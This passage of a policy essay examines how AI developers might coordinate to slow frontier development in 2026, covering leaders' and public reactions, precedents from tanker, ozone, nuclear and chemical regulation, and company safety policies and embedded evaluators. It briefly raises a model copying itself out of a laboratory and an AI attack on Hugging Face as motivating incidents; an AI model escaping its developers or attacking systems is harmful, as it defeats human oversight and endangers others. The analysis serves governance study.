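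Altman's reply was the most definite. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access. All four men backed slowing down in general and two promised to admit evaluators, but none of the replies included a limit on how fast development should go. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

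The promises about evaluators are more informative than the calls for everyone to slow down. A company loses nothing by calling for a slowdown, but inspection can deprive a cheat of the lead it hoped to build in secret. A company that really gives evaluators access therefore gives its rivals some reason to trust it more, provided that the evaluators can see enough and are free to report it.

Executives may also have endorsed pacing for political reasons. The essay came 52 days before midterm elections, when data centres were unpopular and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. An executive who would rather race might endorse pacing for that reason alone, so it is not certain that executives even want everyone to slow down. However, Altman said in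 an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale is expensive, which is some evidence of sincerity, although a company can have other reasons for it.

### Leaders who reject a slowdown

President Trump answered the next day, blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

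In his remarks, Trump claims that the danger is small and that coming second is worth very little. Both claims favour racing in Abraham and colleagues' inequality for two countries. In their example, the winner's prize is 100 and a country that holds back has a 20% chance of winning. If the loser's payoff falls from 40 to 0, the gain from accelerating rises from 18 to 30. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the shared danger reduces each country's payoff by more than 30, and Trump thinks the reduction is almost nothing. If he is right about the danger, two racing countries lose nothing by failing to agree, so there is no coordination failure to fix.

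Trump's allies also regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

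This challenge would be a poor test of a single company, since even a sincere developer in the coordination game refuses to be strict alone. It is harder to dismiss when put to all four laboratories together. If each really would slow down once the others did, and no other developers mattered, a joint announcement should be enough. They might still fail to make one for innocent reasons, such as fear of antitrust law or of a competitor outside the group, which for Amodei is China. But we would also expect no announcement if each hoped to gain from the others' restraint.

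Some people in the industry put winning first well before September. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pairs it with an essay against safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. Transformer points out that the people who make this argument benefit from it. Both sides can therefore be accused of self-interest, so the accusation does not help much in deciding who is right about the payoffs.

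### Chinese responses

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Chinese officials responded mostly to these demands. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

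Chinese leaders say they want common rules. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These statements are even further from a promise to follow than the American ones, because they concern governance in general, not the speed of development. As for the companies, Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

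Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the obvious question from Beijing's point of view: if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind races even when the leader pauses, and a plan designed to preserve the American lead gives such a state little reason to join.

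### Surveys of the public and of researchers

The case for a coordinator also depends on what is good for the public, and most people in the United States seem to want slower AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults taken between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

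The figure in February was almost the same. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the answers in the September poll leave almost no room for the undecided. Excluding those who were not sure, Pew's "too quickly" share was 75%. The two figures are therefore hard to compare, and they don't show whether the events of the summer changed many people's minds or nobody's.

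Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the September poll, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important task for the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Since 64% thought development was too fast, some of them must also have rated competing with China as extremely or very important. The published results do not show how many of these people would want their country to slow down if China did not.

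AI researchers were much more divided in a large 2023 survey. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that about 35% wanted slower development, a similar share wanted it faster and 27% thought the current pace was right. 15.6% wanted it "much faster", three times the share who wanted it "much slower". AI systems could do far less then, so many researchers may have changed their minds, but the survey is a reason not to treat the signatories of July 2026 as a sample of the field. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of another survey of researchers as complaining that a wide range of views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

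The usual survey questions also don't specify whether they are about all developers or only the respondent's own. A 2025 survey described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asked people for their position on "when we should build AGI", with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". A respondent who wants to wait may have either in mind.

An informal forum poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, covered global and unilateral pauses separately. Support was strongest for pausing AI now if the whole world did so, and close to zero for pausing unilaterally. The poll had only about 30 self-selected voters, so it cannot show how common either view is. Both games predict this contrast, so it would have been more useful to ask whether voters would honour a pause that everyone else had joined.

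### Katja Grace's argument

Five months before the September statements, Katja Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) why an agreement should be so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all said that AI posed a huge risk, and all were rich, clever and powerful. Grace thought that if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, they could surely win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. Those people included China's leader, but Grace saw no sign that anyone had seriously tried to persuade him. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace had already argued that trying to stop anyone from building such dangerous machines was at least worth considering.

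One commenter on *An easy coordination problem* argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have power that others may withdraw if progress stops. This explains why none of them would pause alone. It is a less convincing argument against a joint pause, because investors could then move their money out of AI but not to a faster laboratory. Another commenter doubted that chief executives control their companies as fully as they suggest. The signatures of several chief scientists in July weaken that objection as it applies to research staff, but not to shareholders.

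Other replies deny that the leaders want the same thing. The leaders might be confused when they talk about danger, or trying to impress investors. They might overrate their own chances, as governments have done before wars. Or they might prefer a gamble to a compromise. One commenter imagines Anthropic and OpenAI choosing between a deal that gives each of them half of the world's resources and a race that gives each a 49% chance of taking everything, with a 2% chance that the world is destroyed. A leader who values half of the resources at half the value of the whole would take the deal, since 0.50 is more than 0.49, but one who values half at only 0.40 would prefer the race, even if they fully trusted the other side.

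Distrust of a rival's competence could also lead a company to race. If Anthropic were nearly certain that a superintelligence built by Musk's company would be misaligned, it might try to build one first, even at a 50% risk of its own system failing. But a pause covering both companies would also stop Musk's company from building one, so this is a reason to race only if Anthropic thinks nobody could verify that both had paused.

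One commenter thought a pause would require powerful people to be frightened of what they were building, and that this fear was missing. By September, Amodei at least was describing something close to it. All four of the leaders Grace had named then endorsed a slower pace within a day, so agreeing in public was about as easy as Grace had suggested. Winning over the other people whose support was needed was harder, as Trump rejected the idea the following afternoon and Beijing read it as a plan to contain China.

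## Case histories from shipping, ozone, nuclear power and chemicals

A company that publicly endorses a standard may still not follow it. Other industries faced the same problem decades ago. Coordinators with very different powers tried to bring rivals up to a common safety or environmental standard in oil shipping, the manufacture of ozone-depleting chemicals, American nuclear power and the American chemical industry.

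Unlike an experiment, these case histories cannot show what would have happened without a coordinator, so a good outcome might have come about anyway. Researchers also tend to choose famous programmes, which are often well known because they succeeded, and there is little to study in an industry that never managed to set up a coordinator. Comparisons within a case, such as between two rules for the same ships, are therefore more informative than the fact that a case turned out well.

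### Two rules for oil tankers

Until the 1950s, tanker crews returning from a delivery filled some cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and washed out the others. They emptied the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. According to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995), about 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage. Together, tankers discharged a million tons or more a year, twice as much as accidents spilled.

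Dumping oily waste at sea was the cheapest way for shipowners to get rid of it, and most of the harm fell on seabirds and other people's beaches. An owner who stopped alone would have paid more and made almost no difference to the sea, so the owners were in a prisoner's dilemma. Britain led the first attempts to regulate them. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, counts more than a decade and a half of failed policies before the United States took over the lead. The United States wanted clean seas more than Britain did and had more power to get its way.

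The treaty that emerged, known as MARPOL, regulates the same oil in two ways. One set of rules limits what a captain may discharge:

- near the coast, only water that leaves no visible trace of oil;
- farther out, at most 60 litres of oil per mile;
- over a whole voyage without cargo, at most 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which for the average tanker is less than 7 tons instead of 400.

The other set prescribes equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 must have separate tanks for ballast water and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. Older ones need at least one of the two.

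On paper, the discharge limits were the better policy, because they would have ended almost all of this pollution at lower cost if captains had obeyed them. Mitchell reports that separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling saved $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. The oil companies supported the limits. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

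Tanker owners' compliance with the equipment rule was "dramatically higher" than captains' compliance with the discharge limits, according to Mitchell (1994), *Regime design matters*. To enforce the first two limits, a state had to use ships or aircraft to catch a tanker in the act. Only the state where the tanker was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that a port state usually may not act on a discharge in another state's waters unless one of the states concerned asks it to. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could catch offenders under the third limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste. But exporters had little to gain from clean beaches elsewhere.

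An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has separate ballast tanks, and the port can detain a ship that lacks them, which costs the owner money every day. The owner decides whether to fit the tanks only once, when ordering the ship, whereas a captain can break a discharge limit on every voyage. A second article by Mitchell (1994) credits rules that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

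The comparison is unusually good for a case history because the two rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both were tempting to break. Differences in how much countries cared about the sea therefore cannot explain the result. But the rules differed in several ways, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether visibility, detention or the single decision mattered most.

### How port entry changed the game

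Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that port access turned the equipment standard into a coordination game. Suppose an owner would lose $20 million over a ship's lifetime if every port turned it away, and proportionally less if only some did. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million, so they pay for themselves once ports with a quarter of the trade refuse ships without them. Below that share, each owner does better without the tanks.

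States face a similar choice. A state that bars tankers without the required equipment loses a lot of trade if most tankers lack it, but little once most have it. Each state that joins therefore gives more owners a reason to buy the equipment, and each owner that buys it reduces the trade the next state would lose by joining. Discharge limits have no such effect, because having more signatories doesn't make it easier to catch a captain who breaks the limits alone at sea.

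A large importer can start this process almost by itself. The United States wrote similar equipment rules into its own law in 1978, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave inspectors instructions for enforcing them alongside the new international ones. The United States also wrote double-hull rules into its own law in 1990, and MARPOL members adopted matching rules two years later. The National Academies' *Economic Impact of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* projected that replacing existing tankers with double-hulled ones would be the most expensive part of the change.

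The effect weakens where ports inspect less. Grdović Gnip and Velkavrh, in *To pollute or not to pollute?*, model shipowners' decisions about whether to discharge oil and other ship waste into the Adriatic Sea. In their model, owners generally do best to comply in the waters of countries that belong to the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to coordinate port inspections. Elsewhere they do better to pollute, because inspections are rare and expected fines are low.

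### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. When a country stops using CFCs, it bears the cost, but all countries benefit. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett therefore classes ozone protection as a prisoner's dilemma in its basic form.

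The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed the payoffs with a participation threshold and trade restrictions. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members. Barrett points out that, with such sanctions, every country prefers to join if enough others do. Joining the treaty therefore resembles a coordination game, although cutting emissions is still a prisoner's dilemma.

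The threshold and the sanctions reinforced each other. Suppose a country does better to join once members make up 40% of the market. It would stay out of a treaty that covered 30%, and if all countries reasoned this way, the treaty would never grow. Under the threshold, however, ratifying committed a country to nothing until members made up 67% of the market, and by then it would be better off inside.

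Trade sanctions often fail because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks the threat of sanctions was credible here because members feared that without them, production would move to non-members and undo their cuts. When Russia threatened not to comply, other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and that was enough to get it to comply. Members also covered poorer countries' compliance costs, which made it fairer to threaten those countries with sanctions.

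*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol and that every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

However, ozone was an easier problem than most. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed, scientists agreed on the cause, and people could easily understand a higher risk of skin cancer. For most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. Those states were not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the first cuts. The trade restrictions therefore probably explain more about why reluctant countries joined than about why the treaty got started.

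Barrett (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and suggests giving it coordination problems. But someone has to turn a dilemma into a coordination game first, and even then success is not certain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that tying trade to a shared goal creates a coordination game "at best". Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. They are especially awkward for climate change, because producing almost anything causes emissions.

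### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear companies had more in common than the tanker owners. After Three Mile Island, all of them stood to suffer from another accident, and they had little to gain by undercutting one another. King and Lenox contrast nuclear power with the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They note that there were few nuclear companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. If the developers' table described these companies, the reward for being lax while a rival was strict would be closer to 7 than to 12.

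The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) includes staff from other power companies on its inspection teams. These inspectors know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, so a bad result is embarrassing even if nobody outside the industry hears of it.

INPO could also refer a plant to a regulator. King and Lenox report that it had twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Two referrals in about twenty years suggest that INPO rarely had to carry out the threat of referral, though they might also mean that it was reluctant to report its own members.

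Insurance tied the companies together further. Under federal law, all reactor owners share the bill if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants and requires them to belong to INPO. A company that left INPO would therefore lose this coverage as well as its good name.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this. They can inspect their customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged box-ticking. For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers against catastrophes. He expects governments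 would have to make this cover compulsory, because it is unlikely to emerge otherwise. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and no American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. But serious accidents were rare before 1979 too, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. We cannot separate the effect of peer inspection from that of the regulator or the insurer, since every American plant had all three.

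### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act together. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of all chemical companies, because most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

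In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up certain procedures and employ certain specialists, but let them choose their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

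These rules made a prisoner's dilemma possible. A member that cleaned up paid the full cost but shared the better reputation with every other member, including those that did nothing. Membership also made the companies that did nothing harder to distinguish from the clean ones, an effect King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen.

They tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of business. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members ran about a third of the facilities.

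Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members cleaned up faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at the industry as a whole might have called the programme a success.

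Companies chose whether to join, so non-members are not a true control group. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. The programme might even have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to non-members.

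The chemical industry later changed its Responsible Care programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified a new security programme. King later concluded that effective programmes need impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

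### How commercial interests slow a committee

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010; final version 2012) measured how commercial interests affect standard-setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Like the USB connector, these standards are largely self-enforcing, so the members face a coordination game, but they may disagree about which standard to choose.

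Between 1993 and 2003, companies became more involved in the committees. Simcoe measured this with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of participants from the private sector. Each additional percentage point was associated with 7.8 more days to finish a standard. The share rose by 30 points in the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months.

The task force also publishes documents that present ideas without endorsing them. These pass through the same process, often in the same committees, but companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them as a comparison group to account for ordinary delays, which makes this evidence stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

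Delay can be useful, because proposals can improve while a committee argues. In Simcoe's model, the argument lasts too long when members profit from having their own proposal chosen and cannot easily compensate the losers. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions. An AI company could also profit from having its own tests chosen as the standard, because it would have less to change than its rivals.

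### How AI compares

AI differs from these four cases in how easily outsiders can check conduct, how fast the technology changes, and how much a party gains by breaking an agreement.

| Case | Can outsiders check conduct? | How fast does the technology change? | What does a defector gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment | Yes, in any port | Slowly, since ships last for decades | About $5 million per ship |
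| Ozone | Mostly, through trade in the chemicals | Slowly, and substitutes existed | Little for most countries |
| Nuclear power | Yes, at a small number of fixed sites | Slowly | Little, because competition was weak |
| Chemicals | Emissions yes, management practices barely | Moderately | The cost of cleaning up |
| AI | Only with access inside the company | Within months | Possibly a large share of the market |

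The tanker rule and the Responsible Care codes both prescribed means instead of results, but only the tanker rule worked well. A separate ballast tank keeps oil and water apart whatever the captain intends, while a management procedure achieves nothing unless managers act on it. Many AI safety commitments are more like the chemical codes. For example, the internal safety teams that six companies promised the White House could be powerful or have no influence. A required test that an outsider can repeat would be more like the ballast tank. Askell and colleagues expect customers to have little accurate information about how safe a complex AI system is, so customer pressure is unlikely to make up for weak commitments.

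Refusing entry also works less well for AI. A tanker has to enter a port to earn money, but a company can use a powerful AI system internally, for example to build the next one. A government could therefore keep the system off its market without removing the danger. Evaluators inside the company would have to do what port inspectors do for ships.

AI safety standards may also need frequent updates, because new models may make a safety test obsolete within a year, whereas a rule about ballast tanks stays useful for the life of a ship. The early tanker rules failed for more than fifteen years before anyone replaced them. The eight-month delay that Simcoe attributes to commercial participation alone would use up most of the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about AI swarms. The ozone treaty is more encouraging, since its members renegotiated it several times in its first decade, but they still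 took 23 years to phase out CFCs worldwide. An AI coordinator would need the power to update its standard without negotiating a new agreement each time.

The size of the potential gains from cooperation may matter most. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would achieve the most, because deterring free riders then takes severe penalties, which countries are reluctant to impose. A port that turned away one tanker could get its oil from another, but a country that shut out the leading AI developer might have no equal substitute, and its companies would fall behind foreign rivals that kept using the system. A threat to shut out a developer is therefore more believable when others can match its product than when it has a clear lead.

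## What AI companies and governments did between 2023 and 2026

AI companies have had some kind of coordinator since July 2023, when the White House first collected safety promises from them. For most of that time, coordinators could do little more than announce a standard.

| Arrangement | Start | Coordinating functions |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Announcement |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Exchange of information among members |
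| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Announcement, with a deadline |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Fines for companies that break their own safety policies |
| European Union's enforcement powers | August 2026 | Verification, fines and limits on market access |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Verification, on terms each company negotiates |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Announcement, plus auditors whom the companies hire |
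| Paris Call | November 2026 | Announcement |

None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made the first promises to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to let insiders and outsiders test new models before release and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

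In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54%. These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. But if it doesn't, rivals cannot tell whether it is protecting its weights, so a promise like this does little to build confidence.

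OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its members exchange information about threats and good practice, but the forum has no inspectors, unlike the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised governments to publish a safety policy by February 2025. The policy had to state at what level the company would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. By early 2025, 12 companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

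The deadline probably mattered, since most of the nine policies from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared within weeks of it. Those three companies had published before the summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot explain their policies. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's example with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write theirs. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety practices before its own summit in November 2023, and either Anthropic's example or that request could have been enough.

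Publishing a document on time takes little effort, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has done it. The companies' handling of the documents afterwards is better evidence of how strict they were willing to be.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central promise, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. The policy already made an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. Later policies, at Anthropic and elsewhere, gave more weight to rivals' conduct.

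| Policy | What happens if rivals are less strict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of the policy may depend on whether others "adopt similar protocols" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
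| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause |

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that lower safeguards would not add meaningfully to the risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not stop one, because the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

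All these clauses fit the coordination game, but they are weak evidence that the companies are in it. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma would also like such a clause, as an excuse to lower safeguards it wanted to lower anyway. The OpenAI and DeepMind clauses also work in only one direction, because neither company promises to become stricter when a rival does.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main reason was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. Time magazine reported that Anthropic replaced the old promise with promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe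 was significant. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The company's explanation fits what the developers' table predicts, but there are others. Its models were approaching the thresholds at which the promise would have started to cost money. SB 53 had also come into force eight weeks earlier. That law lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation such as breaking its own published policy, which gives every company a reason to publish a policy that is easier to keep.

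Some people had relied on the old wording. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Outsiders had no power to enforce it. According to its list of versions, Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July.

### A gap between the policies

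*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) examines what happens when prevention fails. The three companies' policies specify internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but not how companies, cloud providers and governments would coordinate in a crisis. If a model copied itself out of a laboratory, for example, these organisations might first discuss it while it was already spreading. Mengesha thinks they underinvest in preparing because each would pay the full cost of its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

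The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios.
2. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. Those who file good plans get benefits such as access to public computing power. They may also post a bond, which they lose if a trigger occurs and they do nothing.

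The bond would make the plans in this registry more credible, since without one a company could file an impressive plan and ignore it. Mengesha argues that transparency alone may still improve coordination a good deal. That is plausible for accidents, where everyone wants to respond and needs to know who will do what, but less plausible for a decision to stop development, where a company might gain by continuing after the others stop.

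Mengesha says the policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if safeguards are missing. But Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause by the time the paper appeared.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checks on the companies' internal work began before Amodei promised, in his September 2026 essay, to embed evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations. METR (2026) separately reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version as a result.

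The checks became more ambitious after September. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture within a week, and in October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Details of OpenAI's programme came out on 16 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like for METR's team | Limited to agreed projects |
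| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic may redact non-public information | Apollo Research publishes two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than the one Altman had promised nine weeks earlier. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that require Apollo Research to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company has not approved in advance. The terms also require OpenAI's formal confirmation before Apollo Research publishes what employees tell it, unless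 it can establish the facts independently. The assignments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. The programme does give Apollo Research the right to say publicly what it could not examine, so readers can discount a reassuring report if the evaluators saw little.

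METR's first assessment under the closer arrangement at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows why full disclosure is difficult. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals want to know both whether Anthropic is being careful and how it makes progress, and the same documents can reveal both.

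An evaluator that all sides trust could solve this by sharing its verdict while keeping the evidence confidential. METR, which works inside both companies, comes closest to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. But it cannot order a pause, and each company negotiates its own terms with METR.

Payment is another weak point. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic listed independence among the requirements for an evaluator, including holding no equity in the company under evaluation, though an evaluator without shares may still want its contract renewed. Bova and colleagues propose withholding payment from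 inspectors who miss something, but someone other than the company would have to find the mistake.

Incidents helped create the demand for evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. NPR also mentions public worry and Anthropic's example as background to Altman's promise. The timing supports the influence of Anthropic's example. The attack was public by the start of August, but Altman promised evaluators only on 12 September, two and a half hours after Amodei did. Incidents and public concern may have made OpenAI willing to act, and Anthropic's public commitment may have determined when it did.

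### The White House Accord and its deadlines

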